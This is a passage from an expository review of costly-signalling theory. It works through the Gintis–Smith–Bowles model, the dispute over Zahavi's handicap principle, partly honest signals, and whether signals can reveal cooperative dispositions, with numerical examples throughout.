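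Theorem 1 does not require c to be positive. The upper limit on p disappears whenever c is below s, even if helping costs high-quality members nothing. In the example, signalling would then be honest whenever more than a fifth of the group was of high quality.

Gintis and colleagues also mention a version in which both types have the same signalling cost, c, but a low-quality signaller gains less from each ally, s′ instead of s. Signalling is then honest when s > pc > s′. For example, if c = 2, s = 1 and s′ = 0.5, it is honest for p between 0.25 and 0.5. The model therefore works with either difference that Grafen allowed for, in costs or in benefits.

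Some signalling can persist in a group outside the honest range. Gintis and colleagues assume that all signallers follow the same strategy, because mixtures are known to be unstable in games where the two sides have different roles. But that result applies to games in which players in the same role don't affect one another, and signallers here compete for allies. At p = 0.6, each high-quality member who stops signalling leaves more allies to the others. Once half the group signals, each signaller has two allies, which just covers the cost of 2. Five in six high-quality members then signal, and neither they nor the rest would gain by switching. If a few more stopped, the benefit of signalling would exceed its cost, so they would start again. Gintis and colleagues' equation for the growth of honest signalling settles at the same point.

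Something similar can happen at p = 0.1. Low-quality members join in until a fifth of the group signals and the return has fallen to 5. Half of the signallers are then of low quality. A partner who chooses among the signallers gets 1.9 after monitoring is deducted, while one who picks at random gets 1.2, so partners would still use the signal.

### Both signalling and silence are stable

Theorem 2 addresses whether a population would reach the honest equilibrium and stay there. Gintis and colleagues let strategies spread according to payoff. They track the share of members who signal honestly, while the rest never signal, and the share of partners who choose among signallers, while the rest choose anyone.

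Two states are stable, provided that honest signalling is possible at the current p and c is positive. In the first, everybody signals honestly and every partner watches for signals. In the second, nobody signals or watches. The second is stable because a lone signaller loses c without attracting extra allies, and a lone watcher loses ν without seeing any signals.

The stability of a population without signals depends on the monitoring cost, which was a late addition to the model. In the simplest version in the draft by Smith and colleagues, monitoring was free, and such a population always moved to signalling as soon as a few signallers appeared. They thought it implausible that every possible costly signal should be in use, so they assumed that monitoring has a cost and that a partner sometimes fails to form an alliance it seeks.

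Gintis, Smith and Bowles claim in their abstract that signalling can spread when it is rare, which seems to conflict with the stability of a population where nobody signals. The conflict is mild if the monitoring cost is low. In the example, at p = 0.3, the tipping point comes when about 1.2 per cent of signallers are honest and 0.7 per cent of partners watch. Above both figures, the population moves to full signalling. One honest signaller and one watcher in a group of 20 are well above them. The threshold is so low because the few early signallers share all the watchers. At a monitoring cost of 0.5, the tipping point rises to about 7 per cent of signallers and 4 per cent of partners, which is harder to reach by chance.

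### Three routes to signalling

Gintis and colleagues offer three ways for a group to leave the silent state. In the simplest, a few signallers and watchers may appear together by chance and take the group past the tipping point. They argue that the reverse move is much less likely, since most members would have to stop signalling and watching at about the same time.

In the second route, high-quality members at first gain directly from providing the benefit, so c is negative. A strong hunter might hunt large game for its own meals and feed others with the leftovers. Such members provide the benefit even if nobody is watching, so partners gain by choosing them, and only the signalling state is stable. Once partners are used to watching for such acts, signals that give more to the group can replace the original one, even if c is positive for the new signals.

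The third route is kinship. By Hamilton's rule, an average relatedness of r among members lowers the cost c to c₀ − (n − 1)gr, where c₀ is the cost to the helper alone. With c₀ = 2, n = 20 and g = 0.5, c is 2 − 9.5r, which is negative for half siblings (r = 0.25) but positive for first cousins (r = 0.125). Close relatives could therefore start to signal without any watchers. If unrelated people later joined the group, c would return to 2, but the established signalling would persist as long as p stayed in the honest range.

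Gintis and colleagues apply this discount only to high-quality helpers, but low-quality helpers have the same relatives. At r = 0.25, the cost to low-quality helpers falls from 5 to 2.625, and the lower limit on p rises from 0.2 to about 0.38. In a group of half siblings with p = 0.3, low-quality members would therefore signal too. With p = 0.4, the route works both before and after strangers arrive. An average relatedness of a quarter is also a lot to expect in a group of 20.

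The draft included another route to signalling, which the published paper leaves out. If a drought or some other misfortune made the average ally worse than no ally, partners would choose nobody in the absence of signals. A partner who accepts only signallers does equally well, because there aren't any, so this habit can spread by chance until high-quality members benefit from signalling. When conditions improve, nobody has a reason to return to the old behaviour. The argument assumes that watching for signals doesn't reduce a partner's payoff. If it did, the partners who kept watching would do slightly worse than those who had given up on allies, and the habit would tend to die out.

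### What the group gains

Gintis and colleagues compare average payoffs in the two stable states. In their inequality (5), the signalling state is better if

p(1 − [(n − 1)g + s − c]/(h − l)) < 1.

This always holds when the benefit is a public good, because then (n − 1)g is larger than c, the fraction is positive and the bracket is less than 1.

The s in this inequality should not be there. Each partner takes one ally in either state, so the total gain from being chosen is the same. Signalling only changes who receives it. Without s, and with the monitoring cost included, the average gain from signalling is

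(1 − p)(h − l) − ν + p[(n − 1)g − c].

The first part is the gain from better allies, net of monitoring, and the second is the gain from the public good, net of providing it. Both parts are positive whenever monitoring is worthwhile and the signal is a public good, so the conclusion of Gintis and colleagues still holds after the correction. In the example, at p = 0.3, the first part is 1.3 and the second is 2.25, so the average member gains 3.55.

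They add that the group can gain on average even if the signal does harm, provided that it leads to enough good alliances. They are right, but the extra s made this condition look easier to meet than it is. If the signal gives the group nothing (g = 0), the second part is a loss of 0.6 and the average gain is 0.7. If high-quality allies were worth only 0.8 more than low-quality ones, the first part would be 0.46, and the group would be better off without the signal.

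### If quality is inherited

High-quality members earn s/p − c more than low-quality members in the honest equilibrium. If they pass their quality on to their offspring, p will rise, and the signal stops being worth sending once p is above s/c. Gintis and colleagues therefore add two leaks. A proportion z of the offspring of high-quality parents is of low quality, and a proportion w of the offspring of low-quality parents is of high quality. The share of high quality then changes at the rate

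p(1 − p)(s/p − c) − zp + w(1 − p),

which simplifies to their equation (13):

cp² − (c + s + w + z)p + s + w.

This is positive at p = 0, where it equals s + w, and negative at p = 1, where it equals −z, so p settles somewhere in between. With c = 2, s = 1, z = 0.3 and w = 0, the equation becomes 2p² − 3.3p + 1 = 0, and the stable share is 0.4. At that share, high-quality members have an advantage of 0.5, which raises p by 0.12 per period, and the leak lowers it by the same amount. Since 0.4 lies between 0.2 and 0.5, signalling stays honest. A higher signalling cost or a larger z lowers the stable share, while a more valuable alliance or a larger w raises it.

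Gintis and colleagues say that without such leaks, high quality would take over the whole population, but this is true only if c is no larger than s. With z = w = 0, the rate of change is (1 − p)(s − cp), which reaches zero at p = s/c. In the example, this is p = 0.5, where a signaller gains two allies worth 1 each but gives up 2 to signal, so high quality has no advantage. Above this point, the equation gives high-quality members a disadvantage, but only because it assumes that they all keep signalling at a loss. If some of them stop, as they would, the advantage stays at zero. High quality could still spread for other reasons, such as better health, but no longer because of alliances.

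The leaks can also push p outside the range that honest signalling needs. The equation guarantees that p settles between 0 and 1, but honest signalling needs it to settle between s/c′ and s/c. In the example, p stays below the upper limit of 0.5 only if z is larger than w. With z = 0.2 and w = 0.3, p settles at about 0.53, where some high-quality members would already have stopped signalling. It is less likely to fall below the lower limit. If w is zero, p stays above 0.29 even if all the offspring of high-quality parents are of low quality.

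It's not obvious how large z should be. Gintis and colleagues suggest that quality may depend mostly on upbringing, that people may learn it from others besides their parents, or that high-quality members' advantage at one stage of life may be partly offset at another. None of these is implausible, but Gintis and colleagues don't measure any of them.

### Why the signal would be a generous one

Nothing so far explains why signallers should help anyone. The conditions for honest signalling depend on c, c′, s and p, but not on g. Gintis and colleagues acknowledge that a signal that gave the group nothing, or even harmed it, would work just as well. They give four reasons why generous signals might prevail.

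The people who do most for the group may also make the best allies. Someone who defends the group against raiders, for example, may also defend an ally in a quarrel within the group. Let a partner's gain from a high-quality ally be h = h₀ + ag, where g is how much the ally gives to the group, h₀ is the part of the gain that does not depend on g, and a measures how far public generosity carries over into private alliances. With h₀ = 2 and a = 2, an ally who gives g = 0.5 is worth 3, and one who gives g = 1 is worth 4. Partners who look for the larger gift do better, so they become more common, and larger gifts then attract more allies. Larger gifts spread as long as the extra allies are worth more than the extra cost of giving. The argument depends on a being positive, which is a claim about people that the model can't establish.

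Another reason is reciprocity. Even if a is zero, partners may prefer those who have given them the most. Gintis and colleagues point out that this preference does not lower a partner's payoff, so selection does not work against it. But it does not raise the payoff either, so selection within the group does not favour it. The preference would have to spread by chance or come from somewhere else.

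Generous acts may also draw a bigger audience. If only a fraction f of the group sees a signal, each signaller's return falls from s/p to fs/p. In the example, at p = 0.3, a signal seen by everyone returns 3.33 and one seen by half the group returns 1.67, which is less than its cost of 2. A feast attracts people who want to eat, so it can be an efficient way to be noticed. Gintis and colleagues cite the turtle hunters of the Torres Strait as a case that fits.

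Gintis, Smith and Bowles also discuss chimpanzees, which share food outside the family mainly when they have hunted it in groups. One team found that the best predictor of how often the males hunted was the number of females in heat nearby. Another team, studying a different population, found that only the number of adult males mattered. The first result suggests that males trade meat for sex, and the second that they trade it for support. Gintis and colleagues reply that both results fit signalling to an audience. That is fair, but because signalling would fit either result, neither supports it much. Gintis and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases of food sharing, human or chimpanzee, nobody has enough information to say whether the signal really is easier for better hunters to send.

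The last reason is competition between groups. Some groups will have settled on signalling and others on not signalling. Groups with generous signals should be richer, better at surviving and stronger in conflicts, so their customs may spread. The paper does not model this competition.

These are reasons to expect generous signals to be more common, but signals need not be generous. A hunter can show skill by pursuing prey that is hard to catch and barely worth eating. Rich people can consume in public or destroy their wealth, as in some competitive feasts among the Kwakiutl of the north-west coast of North America. A strong man can start fights. Gintis and colleagues list these examples, along with duelling and openly breaking social rules, and say that ample evidence from people and other species contradicts any claim that helpful signals always win.

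### Punishing as a signal

Gintis and colleagues also apply the model to public goods other than food, including raiding, defending the group and punishing people who don't do their share. Punishment has long been difficult to explain in the theory of cooperation because it is itself a public good. Everyone benefits when somebody punishes a cheat, but each person would prefer somebody else to do it.

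Suppose each member can contribute, at a cost of k, to produce a benefit b that all n members share equally. A member who doesn't contribute saves k − b/n. With b = 3, k = 1 and 20 members, that is 0.85, so a penalty of at least 0.85 removes the incentive not to contribute. If high-quality members can impose this penalty at a cost of c and low-quality members only at a higher cost of c′, the conditions are the same as before. Only the high-quality members punish, and they do so because it wins them allies.

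Gintis and colleagues described this use of the model as untested. They also doubted that punishing attracts an audience the way food does. Another difficulty is that if punishment works and everybody contributes for fear of the strong, the strong have no chance to show their strength to potential partners. The signal could last only if some people kept cheating, or if the threat alone were visible and impossible to fake.

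### Quality is not a preference

The hidden trait in the 2001 model is what Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022), in *Explaining costly religious practices*, call a relatively fixed quality, like strength or wealth, rather than a disposition such as generosity. Everyone in the model acts to raise their own material payoff. A strong member with no concern for others provides the public good, while a weak member who cares about the group would lose by providing it. The model therefore explains how costly help can last among selfish people, but not how prosocial preferences could survive.

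The difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma also disappears, because nobody has to cooperate inside an alliance. A partner gets h from a high-quality ally whatever that ally wants to do. High-quality members bear only the cost of the signal, so the condition that makes them willing to signal also ensures that they get a higher payoff than low-quality members. A cooperator who also had to bear a cost k for every ally would need a larger return.

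Gintis, Smith and Bowles come close to describing a hidden preference when they explain why *a* might be positive. They suggest that a large gift to the group may reveal a willingness to share fairly with allies, or an ability to keep commitments. But in the model *a* is just a number. A selfish member of high quality could give the same gift at the same cost and then share nothing with its allies, and partners could not tell the difference.

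Choice is also one-sided, because the members that partners choose can't refuse. In the honest equilibrium every partner, including the low-quality ones, gets a high-quality ally. Signallers therefore gain allies, but allies aren't matched by quality, and the index of assortativity is zero. This works only because a signaller can take on any number of allies, each of whom gains as much as if it had the signaller to itself. For simplicity, Gintis and colleagues did not model allies who become less valuable as more people share them. If each signaller could take only one ally, the return from signalling could not exceed s, which is 1 in the example, so no one would signal at a cost of 2.

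## Does an honest signal have to be wasteful?

A signal can be honest without being wasteful, because the cost that a cheat would incur keeps it honest, and an honest sender's cost can be much smaller. Zahavi held that waste makes a signal believable, which would mean that cooperators who want others to recognise them must always give up part of what they gain from one another. But Theorem 1 of the 2001 model requires helping to be costly only for low-quality members and lets it cost high-quality members nothing. Later work showed that signals in general can be honest without being wasteful.

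### What a cheat would pay

Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, uses about the simplest signalling game there is. A signaller is of high or low quality and either gives a display or doesn't. A receiver sees only whether there is a display, and then accepts or rejects the signaller. Receivers want to accept only high-quality signallers, but every signaller wants to be accepted, which is worth V to each of them. The display costs a high-quality signaller C_H and a low-quality one C_L. If receivers accept whoever displays, high-quality signallers will display when V is above C_H, and low-quality ones will refrain when C_L is above V. Honest signalling is therefore stable when

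C_L > V > C_H.

Nobody pays C_L while signalling is honest, because low-quality signallers don't display. High-quality signallers do pay C_H, which has to be below V but has no lower limit. With V = 3:

| Cost to high quality | Cost to low quality | High-quality gain from displaying | Low-quality gain from displaying | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.5 | −0.2 | yes |
| 0 | 3.2 | 3 | −0.2 | yes |
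| −0.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | −0.2 | yes |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | no |

In the last row, high-quality signallers bear the same cost as in the first, and cheaters still benefit. A negative cost means that the display benefits a high-quality signaller even without an audience. Hurd imagines a bird that catches insects in flight and flies better with a long tail. If strong males can grow one at almost no cost, and weak males do better to use the resources for their immune systems, females can rely on tail length. Hurd concedes that such a tail may be better described as a cue, a trait that informs others without having evolved to do so.

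In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed that honest signals can be free even where quality and displays vary by degrees. Hurd thought this unlikely. A sender can exaggerate slightly, and it might seem that honest signals must be costly enough to make even that unattractive. In the 2001 paper's toy model, however, signalling is free up to the sender's true quality and lethal above it, so everyone signals truthfully at no cost. The paper also proves that smooth cost functions can bring the honest sender's cost arbitrarily close to zero.

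The reason is that exaggeration is deterred by how fast the cost is rising at the sender's true quality. What the sender actually pays depends on all the increases up to that point, which can be tiny. Suppose a male of quality q gains s from signalling s, at a cost of sⁿ/(nqⁿ⁻¹), where a higher n makes the cost curve bend more sharply. For every n above 1, his best signal is exactly q, and it costs him q/n. For a male of quality 5:

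| n | Cost of signalling 5 | Net payoff | Cost of signalling 6 | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 910 | −904 |

The signal is honest in every row, and the male who pays least for honesty would lose most by exaggerating.

Lachmann and colleagues do not expect all natural signals to have such low costs, because the cost curve may be unable to bend so sharply. Begging chicks, for example, may attract predators, and the danger is about the same whether a chick is hungry or full. In that case, the models predict that honest begging will be costly.

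### Who makes cheating expensive

Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock with the male sparrow, whose black bib shows how well he fights. The bib takes very few resources to grow, but a rival can test it by starting a fight, and sparrows attack birds that fight worse than their bibs suggest. A peahen can't check a male's genes before mating or punish him afterwards, so the cost that keeps his signal honest has to come from growing and carrying the train. Lachmann and colleagues predict low-cost signals where the two sides want the same thing or where receivers can check the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

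Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, give a similar example from paper wasps. Wasps with more broken dark spots on their faces fight better. Weak wasps with the markings of strong ones suffer more attacks.

Penalties that others impose have the further advantage of being hard to avoid, because a cheat cannot control how others react. When the cost lies in making the signal, selection favours signallers who find a less costly way to make it, and the signal may eventually stop working. The drawback of penalties from others is that honest senders are also punished when they are misread, and this will happen often if receivers punish small exaggerations severely.

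Some biologists don't count a signal as costly if punishment keeps it honest, since honest senders may bear no cost and the punishment itself needs explaining. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, replies that biologists do count the peacock's risk of being eaten as a cost, and that this risk also depends on how other animals react. Fraser accepts that punishment needs an explanation but sees this as a separate question.

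People can usually check whether a partner is cooperative only after the partner has had the chance to cheat. Suppose that in the b and k game, with b = 3 and k = 1, a cheat who sends the cooperators' signal is punished with probability m and loses F when punished. Cheating brings no gain if mF is at least 3, for instance if F is 5 and six in ten cheats are punished. Cooperators can then use a free signal and earn 2 each. If only four in ten are punished, a cheat still gains 1 on average. The explanation also requires people who are willing to accept a loss to punish someone they may never meet again.

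### The dispute over the handicap principle

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists should abandon Zahavi's handicap principle. Several early models of his 1975 version failed, partly because a choosy female's offspring inherit the handicap along with the quality. Zahavi later proposed that signals evolve under a special kind of selection that favours waste. Penn and Számadó object that a cost that brings a net benefit is an investment, and that selection favours traits with such costs despite the costs. They repeat Richard Dawkins's point that, by Zahavi's logic, males should evolve to have only one leg and one eye.

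They accept Zahavi's 1977 idea that males adjust their displays to their condition. They argue that Grafen modelled this idea in 1990, and that readers, including Grafen himself, mistook the result for a proof of the handicap principle.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) support the argument with a general method in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. A signaller asks a receiver for an amount z of something, and usually wants more than the receiver would like to give. The method is to work out what else must change with z for the signaller to do best by asking for exactly the receiver's preferred amount.

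For example, let a chick's benefit from z units of food be 6z − z², which is highest at z = 3, while its parent prefers to give 2. Suppose begging for z units also changes the chick's payoff by −2(z − 2) + D, where D is a constant. The total is 4z − z² + 4 + D, which is highest at z = 2, so asking for 3 leaves the chick 1 worse off than asking for 2. D is the net cost or benefit of an honest request, and it can be negative, zero or positive without affecting honesty.

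Számadó and colleagues find that honest signals can be free or beneficial, as well as costly, when fitness is survival multiplied by mating success, as in Grafen's model. They argue that Grafen concluded honest signals are costly because he made two further assumptions: larger signals always cost more, and the worst males send no signal and bear no cost. They also cite evidence that the peacock's train doesn't hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster. A related paper, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, studies the same question in a laboratory experiment with people.

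Grafen has since worked on a model that allows for honest signals with little waste. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) starts with a trait that already varies with quality for reasons other than signalling. For instance, the best tail length for flying might be greater in better males. Let β be the increase in this best length per unit of quality. Once females use tail length to judge males, every male except the worst gains by growing a tail somewhat longer than is best for flight.

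How much longer depends on β. In the model, the excess for high-quality males approaches λσ²/β, where λ is the strength of female preference and σ is how far a male can depart from his best length without much harm. With λ and σ both equal to 1:

| β | Excess length | Fitness lost by departing from the best length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |

When β is large, a weak male would have to grow a tail far too long for him to look strong, so strong males hardly need to exaggerate. When β is small, faking is easier, and strong males must exaggerate much more to stand out. The signal is honest in every case, but it ranges from a cue that wastes almost nothing to a severe handicap.

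Chisausky and colleagues also take a middle position, rejecting the claim that all honest signals must be handicaps but accepting that some may be. The two sides now agree on the main point, that honesty depends on what a signaller would lose by cheating. The remaining disagreement is partly about words and partly about how often real animals give up a lot to be honest, a question only measurement can answer.

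### What this means for cooperators

If a signal is too costly for defectors to send, making it costly for cooperators too doesn't make it more reliable. It only brings cooperators closer to being outcompeted. In the b and k game, a cooperator earns 2 if it signals at no cost and 0.5 if signalling costs it 1.5.

However, none of these results shows that a suitable signal exists. Based on the model of Biernaskie and colleagues, likely candidates are things that cooperators would do anyway for their own reasons and that defectors would have to make a special effort to copy.

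Microbes may provide an example of an honest signal that isn't wasteful. In quorum sensing, many bacteria release substances that let them sense how many others are nearby. In the simulations of *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication*, cooperators give off a basic signal without losing fitness, whereas liars lose fitness by producing it. Liars appeared only when signalling and responding to signals both reduced fitness very little, and even then they were extremely rare. However, the model assumes that cooperators can signal without losing fitness, and it places the microbes on a grid, where cooperators can also benefit from clustering.

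The human equivalent is harder to identify. Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, suggests that hard-to-fake signals are favoured when signallers and receivers have conflicting interests as groups but a particular signaller and receiver have the same interests. This fits cooperators well, because people looking for partners have reason to distrust strangers in general, but a real cooperator and the person deciding whether to trust them both gain if the signal is believed.

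### A free mark and its mimics

Some signals are free for everybody. The standard example is the secret handshake, a private signal that Robson described in 1990 in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, and Skyrms retells the story. The paper is about games with several stable states, some with higher payoffs than others. Newcomers who share the handshake can move a population out of a state with lower payoffs.

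The stag hunt is a game of this kind. The prisoner's dilemma isn't, because its only stable state is universal defection. To see how mimics undo the handshake there, let h be the share of agents who carry the mark and cooperate with anyone else who carries it, and m the share of mimics, who carry the mark and always defect. The rest are natives, who have no mark and defect. Agents meet at random, with b = 3 and k = 1:

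- a handshaker earns 2h − m;
- a mimic earns 3h;
- a native earns 0.

If a tenth of the population are handshakers and there are no mimics, handshakers earn 0.2 and natives earn nothing, so the handshake spreads. But the first mimic earns 0.3. Mimics always earn h + m more than handshakers, and once there are more than twice as many mimics as handshakers, the handshakers earn less than the natives too. The handshakers then die out, and the handshake no longer identifies cooperative partners.

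Charging everyone K for the mark doesn't deter mimics, because whenever 2h − m is greater than K, 3h is too, and mimics still do better than natives.

### Signals that are honest part of the time

The signals discussed so far either separate the types or give receivers no information. Hybrid equilibria are stable states in between, in which some cheats send the signal and receivers believe it some of the time. *Between cheap and costly signals* (Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger, 2013) describes them.

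Suppose that one in five signallers is a cooperator and the rest are defectors. Each asks a receiver, who is always a cooperator, to work with them. With b = 3 and k = 1, the receiver gains 2 by accepting a cooperator and loses 1 by accepting a defector. An accepted cooperator gains 2 and an accepted defector gains 3. Sending the signal reduces a cooperator's payoff by 0.5 and a defector's by 1, which is far too little to deter all defectors when acceptance gives them 3.

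If receivers accepted everyone who signalled, all the defectors would signal, and receivers would lose 0.4 on average. There is an equilibrium in which half of the defectors signal and receivers accept a third of signallers. One in three signallers is then a cooperator, so a receiver who accepts one breaks even on average. A defector who signals gains 3 × ⅓ = 1 on average, which just covers the cost of the signal. A cooperator who signals nets 2 × ⅓ − 0.5, or about 0.17, so cooperators always signal.

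The defectors' cost is far below 3 here, and the gap between the two costs is only 0.5, whereas full honesty in the b and k game needed a gap of more than 1. Partly honest signalling is therefore easier to sustain, but receivers end up no better off than if they had turned everyone away.

When some defectors also signal, cooperators can spread only so far. Cooperators who signal do better than defectors, so their share of the population grows. When it reaches one third, all the defectors signal too. Above that point, receivers can profitably accept everyone, and defectors then earn more than cooperators. If receivers adjust quickly, the share of cooperators among signallers will stay near one third.

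*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) uses simulations to compare how readily handicaps and partly honest signals evolve. The simulations are based on the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which one individual decides whether to give up a resource to another who may or may not need it. When both kinds of signalling were possible, partly honest signals were far more likely to evolve than handicaps. The game is about need, so the result doesn't carry over directly to cooperativeness, but it suggests that fully honest signals may be unlikely to evolve even where they would be stable.

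### Signals without a fixed meaning

In the models so far, receivers can learn something about the sender from the signal because the types face different costs or benefits. Other models start with signals that have no meaning and let responses to them evolve. In Salahshour's *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* (2019), each agent inherits a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for when to cooperate, based on its own signal and its opponent's. Abolhasani and colleagues simplify this in their May 2026 simulations by having agents respond only to the opponent's signal.

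Agents in both models meet at random and play once. They can't look for a partner or refuse one, so a signal can change how a partner behaves but not which partner an agent gets.

Salahshour found that in the prisoner's dilemma about half of the responses in agents' rules were cooperative. Cooperation survives because agents hardly ever use their rules for responding to a rare signal. Cooperating with its senders therefore barely lowers an agent's payoff, so cooperative rules can accumulate through mutation. The signal then becomes profitable to send and spreads, but agents who send it and defect do best. A signal's frequency correlated much more strongly with the payoff it brought (0.93) than with its cost (−0.46).

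Abolhasani and colleagues ran their 1,800 agents and 100 signals through three games. The results for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt were discussed earlier, and those for the snowdrift game were much like those for the prisoner's dilemma. The last column shows what their payoffs imply if signals are ignored and only the average rate of cooperation matters.

| Game | Cooperation in the simulation | Most common pairing | Signals | Expected without signals |
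|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | partial | one cooperates, one defects | keep changing | none |
| Snowdrift | partial | one cooperates, one defects | keep changing | one third cooperate |
| Stag hunt | nearly complete | both cooperate | settle on a few cheap ones | complete, if more than one third cooperate at the start |

Exploiters make one signal after another useless in the snowdrift game, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt a signal that works can stay in use. The last column suggests that signals are essential only in the prisoner's dilemma, since the other two games can support cooperation without them.

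Partial cooperation is also worth more in some games than in others. In this snowdrift game, a cooperator and a defector earn 6 between them, the same as two cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator and a defector earn 5 between them, compared with 6 for two cooperators and 2 for two defectors. They therefore achieve most of the possible gain, but the defector gets all 5.

The results for the prisoner's dilemma held in most settings that Abolhasani and colleagues tried. A larger reward for mutual cooperation made it more common, and very strong selection led to more mutual defection. When each pair played either the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma at random, cooperation declined gradually as the prisoner's dilemma became more likely.

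Abolhasani and colleagues think their account fits badges, styles and rituals that people learn from one another, while the older theory fits displays that depend on lasting differences between individuals. If their account is right, a signal's cost will reveal little about its sender, its meaning will vary from place to place, and it will lose its value once enough people have copied it. Testing this would require records of how particular markers spread and fell out of favour.

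## Can a signal reveal a cooperative disposition, and can those who send it prosper?

Cooperators may want a cooperative partner more than defectors do. If so, a signal can identify them even if it is equally hard for everyone to send. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, cooperators who send the signal still earn lower payoffs than defectors who don't. Several models try to solve this problem, mostly by assuming that partnerships last.

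### What a cooperative partner is worth

When b = 3 and k = 1, the conditional cooperator discussed earlier valued a cooperative partner at 2, while a defector valued one at 3. That conditional cooperator acted out of guilt, which makes cheating less attractive without making cooperation more rewarding, so it gives an agent no extra reason to look for a good partner.

Now suppose that a conditional cooperator feels an extra reward, m, whenever it and its partner both cooperate. It defects against defectors and gets 0, so a cooperative partner is worth b − k + m to it. To a defector, the same partner is worth b. The conditional cooperator will therefore pay more for one exactly when

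m > k.

The same inequality determines whether this agent cooperates at all. With a cooperative partner, it gets b − k + m from cooperating and b from cheating, so it cooperates only if m is above k. An agent that cooperates because of the reward alone will therefore accept a higher signalling cost than a defector will. With m = 1.5, a cooperative partner is worth 3.5 to the conditional cooperator and 3 to the defector, so only the conditional cooperator gains by sending a signal that costs 3.2.

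The incentive condition holds here, but the survival condition fails because signallers earn 2 − 3.2 = −1.2. In this game, it fails for every signal that deters defectors and costs everyone the same. Selection would even favour weaker feelings. A conditional cooperator with m = 1.1 values a good partner at 3.1, less than the signal's cost of 3.2, so it stays out and earns 0. It will leave more offspring than the cooperators with stronger feelings who signal.

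### Altruists and people with a stake

An unconditional altruist values its own payoff plus a fraction a of its partner's, whatever the partner does. Cooperating lowers its own payoff by k and raises its partner's by b, so it always cooperates if ab is greater than k. If a = 0.5 and b = 3, it cooperates whenever k is below 1.5.

If both cooperate, each gets b − k, and the altruist's utility is (1 + a)(b − k). If its partner defects, the altruist gets −k and the partner gets b, for a utility of ab − k. The difference is the value it puts on a cooperative partner:

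(1 + a)(b − k) − (ab − k) = b − ak.

This is less than b, so the altruist would give up less than a defector would to get a cooperative partner. Swapping a defector for a cooperator brings the altruist b, but the new partner bears the cost k, and the altruist gives that cost some weight. The next table compares the agents discussed so far, with b = 3 and k = 1.

| Agent | Utility with a cooperator | Utility with a defector | Value of a cooperative partner |
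|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Conditional cooperator, guilt of 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional cooperator, reward of 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Unconditional altruist, a = 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A signal can still pick out the altruist if sending it helps somebody. Suppose that it costs the sender K and gives other people g in total, and that the altruist cares about them as much as about its partner. The signal then feels to the altruist as if it cost only K − ag, while a selfish agent feels the whole of K. Selfish agents stay out if K is at least b, and the altruist sends the signal if K − ag is below b − ak. Both hold when

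b ≤ K < b + a(g − k).

Such a K exists only if g is larger than k, that is, if the signal does others more good than the altruist's partner loses by cooperating. With g = 2 and a = 0.5, any K from 3 up to 3.5 works. At 3.2, the altruist feels a cost of 2.2 and gets a partner it values at 2.5. But in material terms it is 1.2 worse off than a defector, just like the conditional cooperator.

The loss disappears if caring about a partner reflects a real interest in the partner's fortunes, as it might between spouses or relatives. *Cooperating to show that you care* (2021) calls this interest a stake. In its model, people who value a partner send a costly signal that they will repay trust, and the cost deters those who would not. Suppose one person must win another's trust, neither cooperates without it, and each unit the other gains is worth 0.8 to the first in actual resources or offspring.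 Being trusted and repaying the trust is then worth 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 to the first person. Someone without a stake would betray the trust and gain 3. A signal that costs 3.2 is therefore worth sending only for the person with the stake, who ends up 0.4 better off.

Help can show a willingness to cooperate even if it is worth less to the receiver than it costs the sender, or worth nothing. In the basic version of the model, nobody gains by harming others, and the signal is useful only when the temptation to cheat is high, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, even a selfish person will return cooperation, so the signal adds little. But a stake in another person is specific to a relationship, and two strangers usually have no stake in each other.

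### Partnerships that last

Repetition is the most natural repair for strangers. Let T now stand for the number of rounds that a partnership lasts, and suppose that a cooperator leaves, or stops cooperating, as soon as its partner cheats. Two cooperators earn T(b − k) each. A cheat earns b once. A signal that costs everyone K keeps cheats out and leaves cooperators ahead of non-signallers when

b ≤ K < T(b − k).

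With b = 3, k = 1 and T = 5, a cooperator earns 10 from the partnership and a cheat earns 3, so any K from 3 up to 10 separates the two types. At K = 4, cooperators keep 6 and a cheat would lose 1. Two rounds are enough to create a gap, since two cooperators then earn 4 each, compared with a cheat's 3. No one needs to feel a reward for cooperating, because the payoffs that satisfy the incentive condition now also satisfy the survival condition.

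The weak point is the word "once". A cheat could cooperate for four rounds and defect in the last, earning 4 × 2 + 3 = 11, which is more than the 10 a cooperator earns. Any signal cost high enough to keep this cheat out would therefore keep cooperators out too. Partners who expected the last-round defection would also want to defect a round earlier, and cooperation could unravel backwards from the last round.

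This problem goes away if nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, which makes five rounds on average. An agent who cheats gains 1 now and gives up an expected 8 later. But a selfish agent would also cooperate for this reason, so there would be nobody to screen out. A signal is useful in a lasting partnership only if some people get less than others out of the future, perhaps because they are impatient, expect to leave or cannot resist temptation.

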